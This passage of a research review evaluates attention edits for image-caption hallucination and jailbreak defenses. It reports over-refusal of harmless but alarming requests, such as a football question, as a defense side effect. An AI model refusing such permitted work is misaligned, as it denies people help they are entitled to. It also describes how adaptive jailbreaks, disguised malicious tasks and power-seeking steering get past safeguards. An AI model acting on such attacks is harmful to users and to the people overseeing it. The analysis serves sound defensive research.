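Under the same 64-token limit, CHAIRs still fell by 23%, so the drop wasn't entirely due to the original model writing for longer before the cutoff. But the original model's captions were still 77% longer. Cutting them to about 28 words would make the test fairer and could remove much of the remaining gap. Sandhu and colleagues say that a fully length-matched comparison is still missing.

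The 58% reduction at 128 tokens should also be treated with some caution. If the model always picks its most likely next token, a higher limit can only add text to the end of a caption, so CHAIRs should never fall as the limit rises. But the edited model's CHAIRs fell from 0.230 at 80 tokens to 0.215 at 128, so something other than the limit probably differed between those runs.

The choice of heads mattered. On 200 other images, an adapter trained on 32 random heads from the same layers left CHAIRs at 0.400, about the same as for the original model, while the adapter trained on the selected heads lowered it to 0.100. However, the selected heads might affect when a caption ends rather than which objects it names. Comparing the two adapters at equal caption lengths would help distinguish these possibilities.

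They also tested SPIN, which requires no training and suppresses attention heads that attend little to the image while the model runs. With SPIN, CHAIRs was slightly worse than the original model's at 64 tokens (0.303 against 0.280) and somewhat better at 128 tokens (0.475 against 0.512), where the captions were also six words shorter.

### Longer and more repetitive captions

Zohrabi and colleagues found almost the opposite side effect. They had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 images with and without an attention edit, keeping the prompts and all other settings the same:

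| Average per caption | No edit | Attention edit |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 91.5 | 96.2 |
| Number of different tokens | 53.8 | 49.5 |
| Token pairs that repeat an earlier pair | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| Longest repeated passage, in tokens | 3.2 | 7.0 |

In one case, the unedited model described a pan of rice, broccoli and tomatoes. The edited model started the same way and then wrote "rice pilaf" over and over.

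If five or six captions had looped until the 512-token limit, they could explain the extra length and the longer repeated passages, but not the repeated pairs. For the average for repeated pairs to rise by six percentage points, at least 30 of the 500 captions must have become more repetitive, and probably many more did so mildly.

Zohrabi and colleagues don't name the edit or its strength, so we can't tell whether a gentler version would do the same. They were also promoting a method that doesn't change the model's internals. But their other results show how easily a team could miss this kind of damage. When they tested PAI on LLaVA-1.5, CHAIRs fell from 0.516 to 0.345 and F1 rose slightly, from 0.751 to 0.760. Both scores would look just as good if the captions had become repetitive. PAI also lowered CHAIRs much less on other models, from 0.530 to 0.499 on Shikra and from 0.306 to 0.293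 on MiniGPT-4.

Their own method uses attention only to detect errors. The classifier flags objects that are probably invented, and GPT-5 deletes them from the finished caption. This lowered LLaVA's CHAIRs to 0.176 and left F1 unchanged at about 0.75. Reading attention without editing it therefore worked better in this test than PAI's edit. The classifier's training and test images came from the same collection, though, so it may do worse on other kinds of images.

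### One method at two strengths

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention Distribution to Information Flow for Hallucination Mitigation*, started from nearly the reverse of the usual diagnosis. They estimate that by the last layers, text positions have absorbed more than 80% of the visual information. They therefore move attention toward the text, especially toward tokens on which a few heads already concentrate. If W stands for a head's original weights and W′ for the target weights taken from those other heads, the edit is:

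new weights = (W + ωW′) / (1 + ω)

The balanced setting uses ω = 0.5 and starts at the 9th layer, so the target counts for a third of the blend. The focused setting uses ω = 4 and starts at the 5th layer, which raises the target's part to four-fifths. Both settings also use contrastive decoding, which compares the model's scores for the actual image with its scores for a different one and favors words that depend on the actual image. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 with a limit of 512 tokens:

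| Setting | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.546 | 0.164 | 0.726 |
| Contrastive decoding only | 0.438 | 0.117 | 0.750 |
| Balanced | 0.348 | 0.090 | 0.683 |
| Focused | 0.178 | 0.055 | 0.569 |

Contrastive decoding reduced inventions without lowering recall. Recall was about 7 points lower with the balanced attention edit than with contrastive decoding, and about 18 points lower with the focused edit. Comparing the edits only with the original model makes the loss of recall look smaller.

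On a newer model, Qwen2-VL, the balanced setting lowered CHAIRs from 0.302 to 0.202 and raised recall by a point. The focused setting lowered CHAIRs to 0.188, meaning slightly fewer captions contained an invented object. But recall dropped to 0.419, and CHAIRi, the share of named objects that were invented, rose to 0.070 from 0.053 under the balanced setting. The stronger edit improved CHAIRs by making the model name fewer objects.

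The focused captions were better overall by another measure, a benchmark that compares objects, attributes and relationships with detailed reference captions. LLaVA-1.5 scored 58.0 on it with the focused setting and 52.6 without any edit. Whether the lost detail matters depends on how the caption is used. A blind person relying on a caption to learn what is in a room would probably want it to mention more than 57% of the objects.

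### An edit with little measured loss

In *Focus Matters*, Kim, Yoon and Kong (2026) reduced hallucination with almost no loss on their other tests. Their edit acts inside the image encoder, before the language model generates any text. In the encoder's middle layers, attention concentrates on a few image tokens. Kim and colleagues take the 25% of tokens that receive the least attention and replace their value vectors with the average value vector for the image.

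On LLaVA-1.5, the edit lowered CHAIRs from 0.450 to 0.308 and barely changed F1 (0.742 to 0.741). Replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens lowered CHAIRs only to 0.396. The edit was also fairly specific, cutting the probability of invented object words by about 14% and that of real ones by about 2%.

After the edit, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-2.5 kept roughly the same scores across the categories of MME, a benchmark of general abilities in perception and reasoning about images. But the edit had changed these two models only slightly, lowering CHAIRs from 0.314 to 0.298 in Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.286 to 0.278 in InternVL-2.5. A model can easily keep its other abilities when an edit hardly changes it, so the MME scores are weak evidence of how the larger change in LLaVA affected its abilities.

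The edit also does not directly change attention weights, so it is only indirect evidence about attention steering, though it is good evidence that hallucination can be reduced with few resources. If anything, it supports the point that values matter as well as weights. When Kim and colleagues multiplied the contribution of the least-attended tokens by 5, CHAIRi rose to 0.465 and F1 fell to 0.347, even though those tokens receive very little attention. After the original edit, the language model's attention to the image also rose without steering, from 8.9% to 14.7%, so greater attention to the image can evidently result from a repair made elsewhere.

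### Why the results differ

The strength of the edit explains part of the disagreement, as Zhao and colleagues' two settings show, but its location also matters. In the earlier sycophancy and comic-strip tests, models still worked after edits to well-chosen layers or heads, but the same edits to the lower layers or to every head ruined their answers.

The choice of measurements may matter just as much. Captions score better on CHAIR when they are short or repetitive, recall measures only missing objects, and a repetition score measures neither missing nor invented ones. A team that reports CHAIR and F1 could find no harm in an edit that a team measuring repetition would consider harmful.

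*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang's (2026) survey of 116 works, gives no overall estimate of how well such methods work, because the tasks, model versions and definitions of success differ too much to combine the results. Huang (not the Huang who tested ablation code) recommends reporting caption length and correctly described content alongside CHAIR, and testing whether the model keeps its other abilities.

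It also proposes counting repairs and harms separately. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right. One edit corrects 12 of the 40 wrong answers and spoils 6 of the right ones. A second edit corrects 30 and spoils 24. Both raise accuracy to 66%, but the second spoils 40% of the answers that were right. For a safety fix, the number of spoiled answers could matter more than overall accuracy.

### How moving attention harms other abilities

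Measuring damage doesn't explain it. The best available account of the mechanism comes from text-only models and a form of activation steering. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied query steering, which adds a fixed vector r to a head's queries to encourage some behavior. With λ for the strength, the attention logit becomes:

new logit = q·k/√d + λ(r·k)/√d

The second term acts as a bias on each token, as in attention steering, except that the size of the bias depends on the token's key instead of being set by the operator. Within that head, only the attention weights change. Query steering is therefore close to a direct attention edit, so its side effects are relevant to direct edits.

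Luo and colleagues define an attention head's focus set as the smallest group of tokens that together receive 80% of its attention. In prompts of about 250 tokens, the focus set usually contained fewer than 30. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B toward power-seeking, their chosen test behavior, while it worked on ordinary tasks. Across heads and generation steps, the focus set lost at least 10 percentage points of attention in 31% of cases, and at least 25 points in 10%. The lost attention went to tokens that normally receive almost none from that head.

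Steering lowered accuracy on 100 math problems from 75% to 53%. It also led to a new kind of error: 11% of the steered model's responses contained a false claim that information was missing, while none of the unsteered model's did. For example, when told that a pizza delivery cost $15 and asked for the total with a tip of one-fifth, the steered model output "the cost of the pizza is not provided".

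Query steering works only by moving attention, so preventing all movement would also prevent the steering. When Luo and colleagues tried to approximate this, the steering effect largely disappeared. Their method, SKOP (Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections), mainly blocks the movement of attention from focus tokens to other tokens. In only the 20% of heads most at risk, it finds the directions along which the keys of the two groups differ most and removes them from the steering vector.

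For example, two focus tokens might have keys (3, 1) and (3, −1), and a third token the key (0, 0). If we ignore scaling, a steering vector of (−1, 1) changes their logits by −2, −4 and 0, so both focus tokens lose attention to the third. The focus tokens differ from the third token mainly along the first axis. Removing that axis from the steering vector leaves (0, 1), which changes the logits by +1, −1 and 0. Some steering remains, but it now moves attention mostly between the two focus tokens.

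| Llama-3.1-8B | No steering | Query steering | With SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking score, 1 to 4 | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 26.2% | 11.5% | 25.0% |
| Science questions (ARC) | 66.3% | 34.2% | 65.0% |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 70.5% | 38.3% | 65.2% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 75.2% | 22.5% | 66.6% |

Luo and colleagues report that SKOP reduces the loss of ability by a factor of 5 to 7 while keeping over 95% of the steering effect. On the 100 math problems, accuracy recovered to 70% and false claims of missing information fell to 1%.

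The direction of the steering vectors, not just their size, determined most of the damage. To check whether SKOP worked simply by weakening the steering, a control experiment shrank the original vectors to the same size as SKOP's in the same heads, without changing their direction. The steering effect was about the same as SKOP's, but average accuracy on common sense and math was 36.4%, compared with 62.6% for SKOP and 72.9% with no steering.

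In the abstract they presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Luo and colleagues attribute the side effects of activation steering in general to this rerouting of attention. In the full paper, they limit the claim to query steering, which is what their experiments support. Adding a vector to the running state also changes keys, values and the outputs of feed-forward layers, so it can do damage in other ways.

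The contents of the focus set are also uncertain. Many focus sets probably include the attention sink, and SKOP may help partly by keeping the sink's share of attention steady. The pizza example suggests that tokens with real content lose attention too.

### What this implies for direct edits

Boosting a span directly is safer than query steering in one way. The other tokens all lose the same fraction of their weight, so attention can't drift from an important token to a trivial one elsewhere in the prompt. If the span starts with a share s and the operator multiplies its weight by m before renormalizing, that fraction is:

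1 − 1 / (1 + (m − 1)s)

Suppose a head gives 5% of its attention to an instruction, 80% to the tokens it needs for the task and 15% to everything else. Multiplying the instruction's weight by 5 lowers the task tokens' share from 80% to 67%, and multiplying it by 20 lowers their share to 41%. The first drop, 13 points, exceeds the 10 points that Luo and colleagues used as their lowest threshold for loss. Whether such a drop does harm depends on the head and the values it carries, but it could plausibly explain why strong instruction steering produced fluent answers that ignored the question.

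The same arithmetic may explain why image edits damage captions in different ways. Raising attention to the image takes some attention away from the text already written. The model needs that text to avoid repeating itself and to stop at the right point, so the edit would be likely to cause repetition. Zhao and colleagues shifted attention toward the text instead, and their captions left out more of the image. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A good test would be to raise the image's share of attention while holding the caption's share constant. If the explanation is right, the repetition should disappear.

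An operator could adapt SKOP's idea by fixing the weights of the task tokens and taking attention only from the rest. In the example, the instruction's share could then grow from 5% to at most 20%, because the remaining tokens hold only 15%. If the attention sink makes up most of that 15%, even this gentler edit is risky, because models may also depend on the sink. The learned gates in Heads of Security avoid some of this conflict by treating each head differently, but they have drawbacks too.

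## Whether attention-based fixes hold under attack and in new settings

The edits that damaged image captions did so on ordinary pictures. A safety fix must also work on inputs its designers didn't foresee, including attacks written to defeat it. Jailbreaks are a particularly hard test for attention edits because labeling text by its source can't separate a harmful request from the text that disguises it. Several teams have still built attention-based defenses against jailbreaks.

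### Attention drifts away from the harmful request

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, divided jailbreak prompts into the harmful request and the text that the attacker adds around it. For every head, they computed:

attention rate = attention to the request with the added text / attention to the request alone

The first attack appends 60 tokens to the request and keeps changing them until the model complies. In Gemma2-9B, the median attention rate across heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of the attack to 0.3 at the end. The rate also fell in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The added text was always 60 tokens long, so greater length can't explain these falls.

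For two other kinds of attack, the team had only the finished prompts, so they replaced varying amounts of the attacker's added text with the letter "x". The more of that text they kept, the more often the attack succeeded and the lower the attention rate was. This evidence is weaker, because a string of x's probably attracts less attention than almost any meaningful text. Harmless text of the same length would have made a better comparison.

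Either way, the finding is a correlation. An attack optimized to make the model comply may succeed by drawing attention away from the request, or the loss of attention may be a by-product of an earlier change in the model's state, as it was under harm pressure in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hu and colleagues also examined two defenses that alter the prompt's tokens. They found that stronger settings reduced attack success and raised the attention rate, but altering the attacker's text could easily cause both.

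### Sharpening attention

Their own defense, Attention Sharpening, lowers the softmax temperature for the prompt's tokens while the model writes its reply. If P is the total attention that the current position gives to the prompt, the new weight of prompt token i is:

new weight = P × exp(logit of i / T) / sum over prompt tokens j of exp(logit of j / T)

A temperature T below 1 sharpens the attention weights, and multiplying by P keeps the balance between the prompt and the reply so far. Nobody has to mark which words are harmful, an advantage against jailbreaks.

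But temperature preserves the ranking of the tokens, so sharpening helps the request only in heads where the request is already ahead. Some invented logits show what happens at T = 0.4:

| Logits in the head | Request's share before | Request's share after |
|---|---|---|
| Request 2, attacker's text 1 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Request 1, attacker's text 2 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Attention sink 4, request 1, attacker's text 2 | 0.04 | below 0.001 |

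In the second row, the attack has already drawn attention away from the request, and sharpening draws away more. The third row may be the most common case, because the first token usually receives the most attention. If the edit covers that token, as the paper's definition of the input suggests, sharpening mostly increases attention to this token, known as the attention sink.

Hu and colleagues give two reasons to expect the defense to work. If attention concentrates on the request, the model detects the harm and refuses. If attention concentrates on the attacker's text instead, the model no longer attends to the request, and the attack fails. Under these explanations the defense would succeed whichever way attention moved, so a lower attack success rate can't confirm either one.

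The second reason also fits poorly with the original finding that attacks succeeded as attention to the request fell. Both could be true if a model needs only a little attention to answer a request but more to recognize it as harmful. A moderate loss of attention would then help the attacker, but a near-total loss would make the attack fail because the model could not answer the request. In that case, "restore attention to the request" would describe the method poorly.

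Individual replies should be refusals where attention to the request rises if the first reason is correct, and confused or irrelevant where it falls if the second is. Hu and colleagues do not report how sharpening changes attention to the request, and their attack success rate counts refusals and irrelevant answers the same way.

### What sharpening achieved

Every prompt in the main test came from one of four attack methods and had already succeeded against the undefended models, so attack success without a defense was 1.00 by construction. The win rate measures ordinary usefulness. It is the percentage of 805 everyday prompts on which GPT-4 rated the tested model's answer above an older OpenAI model's.

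| Model | Attack success with sharpening | Win rate, original | Win rate with sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 79.5 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 79.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.47 | 86.8 | 84.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.28 | 87.1 | 84.4 |
| Average | 0.51 | 83.2 | 80.7 |

Sharpening attention halved attack success and lowered win rate by only 2.5 points, but the benefit may not come from sharpening specifically. Attackers had tuned these prompts to the original models, and such prompts can be brittle, so almost any change to the model might make some of them fail. Flattening attention by a similar amount would help test this. If that also halved attack success, the benefit would have little to do with sharpening.

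Token Highlighter, one of the two earlier defenses, shrinks the input vectors of the tokens that contribute most to the jailbreak. It did slightly better on both averages (0.48 and 82.9). Sharpening takes less compute because it needs no additional passes through the model, but this comparison leaves out any time lost by giving up fast attention software.

Hu and colleagues also reran the suffix attack directly against the sharpened models. On average, it succeeded 42% of the time without the defense, 34% at a temperature of 0.4 and 23% at 0.2. Qwen's fall from 63% to 11% accounts for about two-thirds of the overall drop. Llama started at 11%, so it had little room to improve, and fell to 9%.

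This adaptive test is useful, but it covers only one kind of attack, which follows gradients. Sharpening can make gradients less informative without making the model safer. In the first row of the logit table, the gradient of the request's weight with respect to its logit is 0.20 at a temperature of 1 and 0.03 at 0.2. An attacker who follows gradients may get stuck where one who rewrites the prompt based on the model's replies would not. The 23% also can't be paired with the average win rate of 80.7, because the team chose a separate temperature for each model in the main test, and lower temperatures reduce usefulness more.

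### Pointing the model at the request

A more direct edit finds the harmful request and raises attention to it. Jailbreak prompts don't mark which words are the request, so *DETAM* (Li, Jiang and Wei, 2025) prompts a language model to pick out the words that express the user's core intention. It then increases attention to those words in the heads whose attention differed most between failed and successful attacks.

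Averaged over five existing attack methods, success fell from 31.8% to 0.8% on Llama-2-7B and from 61.6% to 2.2% on Vicuna-13B. A prompt telling the models to put safety first reached 3.6% and 17.8%. (The printed formula multiplies the mask that hides later tokens. That mask is normally zero for visible tokens, so the formula as written would do nothing, and the code presumably applies the boost some other way.)

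These reductions are much larger than those from sharpening, and they fit the idea that attention to the request matters. But the attack methods all predate the defense. An attacker who knows the design could try to hide the request from the model that locates it. If that worked, the edit would boost the wrong words.

### Scaling heads instead of weights

AttentionSwitch, which Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTENTIONSWITCH*, released in November 2026, leaves the choice of what to change to training. It multiplies the whole output of a selected head by a number s:

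s = exp(log 5 × tanh(q·w/√d + b))

Here q is the head's query, rescaled to a standard size, and w and b are learned during training. The value of s always lies between 1/5 and 5. If the expression inside the tanh is 0.5, s is about 2.1, and if it is −0.5, s is about 0.48. The same head can therefore be scaled up on one prompt and down on another.

AttentionSwitch scales a head's contribution but leaves its attention weights unchanged. Editing those weights could shift the head's attention from the attacker's text to the request, while scaling only strengthens or weakens the effect of what the head already attends to, although later layers may attend differently as a result. Success with AttentionSwitch is therefore evidence that attention heads are a good place to intervene, but only indirect evidence about attention weights.

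Training pairs harmful prompts with the model's own refusals and harmless prompts with its ordinary answers. It chooses the heads and the scaling together, keeping 20% of all heads. The scaling applies only while the model processes the prompt, and its effects reach the reply through the stored keys and values. These are averages over five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters:

| Measure | No defense | Trained on 30 examples | Trained on 120 examples |
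|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts rejected | 71.2% | 96.6% | 99.1% |
| Ordinary requests answered | 99.1% | 97.7% | 96.8% |
| Harmless but alarming requests refused | 8.6% | 10.1% | 13.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 57.7% | 57.7% | 57.7% |

Refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a question about how to shoot a goal in football, rose with more training data. On Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate for these requests nearly doubled, from 7.6% to 14.0%. Replies took slightly longer, at about 202 milliseconds instead of 197, and training on 30 examples took about a minute.

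Making the scale depend on the query mattered a great deal, since the average rejection rate was only 82.9% with a fixed scale for each head. The exact choice of heads mattered less. Training runs from different random starting points shared about 74% of their heads but performed almost equally well, which would make sense if heads can stand in for one another, as they do in self-repair.

The defense also generalized well to new kinds of attack. When Obidov and colleagues trained it on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks at all, it still rejected 96.4% of the test prompts. They then ran two attacks afresh against this version, one that optimizes a suffix and one that rewrites the prompt in response to the model's replies. Comparing the results with those for prompts made against the original models shows what adaptation adds:

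| Attack | Success on original models | Same prompts, defended models | New prompts made against the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffix | 30.5% | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| Rewritten prompt | 51.1% | 6.2% | 18.5% |

On average, adaptation made both attacks between two and three times as successful, though still far less successful than against undefended models. The defense held up worse on Llama-3.1-8B, where the rewriting attack succeeded 28.5% of the time without the defense and 1.7% with it when the prompts stayed the same. When the attacker could adapt, the attack succeeded 21.7% of the time, so most of the apparent protection disappeared.

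AttentionSwitch did better under these attacks than the two other internal defenses in the comparison, and some rivals report no results for adaptive attacks. *TERM* (2026), another November defense, adjusts the model's running state by an amount that depends on how widely attention is spread. It leaves adaptive attacks and attacks over several turns to future work.

### Three kinds of specificity

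A fix can also resist the attacks it targets while weakening the model somewhere else. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity into three kinds:

1. General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities, such as math.

2. Control specificity means that it keeps behavior closely related to the target. If the aim is to stop needless refusals, the model should still refuse harmful requests.

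3. Robustness specificity means that this related behavior also survives unusual or hostile inputs, such as harmful requests inside a jailbreak.

They tested five methods of activation steering on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The aim was to make the models answer harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The training examples explicitly included harmful requests that the model should go on refusing. These are the results for one of the more careful methods, which removes the part of the steering vector that overlaps with genuine refusal, on Llama-3.1-8B:

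| Kind of test | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Harmless but alarming requests answered | 43% | 100% |
| General | General knowledge (MMLU) | 55% | 54% |
| General | Grade-school math | 45% | 47% |
| Control | Safe replies to plain harmful requests | 97% | 94% |
| Robustness | Safe replies to the same requests in jailbreaks | 55% | 30% |

Safety under jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 percentage points in all 20 combinations of method and model. A developer who read only the first four rows would have released the steered model without seeing this drop.

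This probably happens because a jailbreak makes the model's internal state for a harmful request resemble its state for a harmless one. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal harm score exceeds 1. The prop-knife question scores 1.3, a plain harmful request scores 5, and a disguised one scores 1.2. Steering that subtracts 0.5 from every score fixes the needless refusal and leaves the plain request far above the threshold, but the model now answers the disguised request. Including plain harmful requests in the training data doesn't prevent this, because their scores were never close to the threshold.

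Goyal and Daumé saw a similar pattern when they steered models to rely on facts in the prompt over facts learned in training. The models could still answer from memory when the prompt gave no information, but irrelevant or misleading passages led them astray more often. Attention steering is also used to make a model prefer a new fact to an old one, so it should also be tested with such passages.

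### When a harmless edit weakens refusal

The edit need not concern refusal at all. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, derived one steering vector from examples of compliance with harmless instructions and another from requests for answers in JSON. They then gave the steered models 400 harmful requests, both directly and through an automated attack that revises its prompts. The table gives attack success in percent:

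| Model | Requests | Original | JSON steering | Compliance steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Direct | 0.0 | 11.5 | 16.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | With attack | 77.0 | 88.8 | 94.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Direct | 2.0 | 20.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | With attack | 71.0 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| Gemma-7B | Direct | 3.2 | 15.5 | 25.5 |
| Gemma-7B | With attack | 71.0 | 90.2 | 93.5 |

On Llama-3-8B, JSON steering raised the rate of valid JSON from 63% to 69% and the rate of harmful answers to direct requests by 18 points. The abstract the team presented at ICML 2026 extends the finding in *Steering Externalities* to steering for truthfulness and better reasoning.

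Xiong and colleagues suggest that whether a model refuses depends largely on the first few tokens of its reply. A model that has written "Sorry" tends to keep refusing, while one that has opened a JSON object tends to fill it in. The steered and original models differed most in their predictions for those first tokens, which fits this explanation. Steering also moved the model's internal states for harmful requests toward those for harmless ones, much as jailbreaks did in Goyal and Daumé's experiments. In a preliminary test, mixing harmful prompts into the data for the compliance vector reduced the side effect.

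The problem may also affect larger models. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) audited one common steering method and found that the method's effects on jailbreak success grew with model size. The method also caused more refusals of harmless prompts.

All three studies concern activation steering, so they are not direct evidence about attention weights. An attention edit might well weaken refusals less than steering does, just as InstABoost reduced fluency less. But the studies show which tests an attention edit needs. For example, PASTA's best-known task was JSON formatting. If opening a reply with a JSON object is enough to displace a refusal, boosting attention to the formatting instruction could displace refusals too. Running PASTA on a set of harmful requests would be an easy way to find out.

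A defense that makes models refuse more should still let them answer harmless requests. AttentionSwitch passes a reasonable test of this, with some loss. A robustness test would use harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, such as an elaborate role-play that ends with a question about baking.

### Why passing a set of attacks proves little

A defense with a perfect test score can still fail. If it stops all 100 of 100 randomly chosen attacks, its true failure rate on attacks of that kind could still be about 3%. At a failure rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

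That calculation also overstates how well the defense works, because attackers build on what works rather than choosing at random. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defenses, including some based on prompting and retraining, with success rates above 90% for most. In their original evaluations, most of these defenses had attack success rates near zero.

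Two of the prompting defenses rest on much the same idea as attention steering, that attacks work by distracting the model from the user's request. One marks the trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the malicious task as a necessary step in the user's task. Increasing the model's attention to the user's request wouldn't help much against that, since the attack depends on the model trying to complete that request.

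A finite set of attacks can show that a defense is insecure and how much effort a particular kind of attack needs. Proving security would require an argument that covers every possible input, and none of these attention-based defenses has one. Even the learned gates in Heads of Security mostly failed on one benchmark against attackers with full access to the model.

### Comparing attention edits with prompting and retraining

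Operators rarely need a defense to be perfectly secure, but they do need to know whether an attention edit works better than a well-written system prompt or a round of retraining. Existing comparisons answer this poorly. Obidov and colleagues compared AttentionSwitch with full fine-tuning and found that the fine-tuned models rejected nearly as many harmful prompts. But fine-tuning also reduced four of the five models to roughly chance on MMLU and made them refuse most ordinary requests. The fine-tuning used only a few dozen examples, and a competent developer would have added ordinary data, trained more gently or stopped earlier.

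*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), which compares two retraining methods, is a better example of how to test fixes under attack. It trains a new attacker against each combination of model and defense, using 15 harmful goals, and then tests the attacker on 85 others. It also reports margins of error, which matter when success rates are low. On one fixed test, no attacks succeeded, but the upper limit on the success rate was 3.8%.

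The fixed attacks also show why testing on one model isn't enough. On Qwen3-8B, they succeeded 0% of the time against one retraining method and 18.4% against the other. On GPT-OSS-20B, they succeeded 4.5% of the time against the first method and 0% against the second, although the margins of error for those two rates overlap.

To compare attention edits fairly with system prompts and fine-tuning, researchers would give all three the same model, the same examples and a similar amount of tuning. The person writing the system prompt should be able to revise it on the validation examples, just as the others can adjust a multiplier or a learning rate. Because a defense can lower attack success simply by refusing more requests, researchers would tune each one to refuse the same share of harmless requests that sound alarming, say 10%, and then compare attack success.

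Each defense would face attacks designed for it, and all attackers would get the same number of attempts and the same knowledge of the design. At least one attacker should use only the model's replies, in case the defense works only by making gradients less useful. The attackers should include people as well as programs. The test would also need about 430 independent cases per defense to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 10% and a 5% attack success rate. Many of these experiments use only 100 goals.

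The comparison should include combinations, since an operator can use a system prompt, retraining and an attention edit together. If the prompt and retraining already stop most of the unsafe behavior that the edit would stop, the edit may not be worth the slower attention code and extra refusals.
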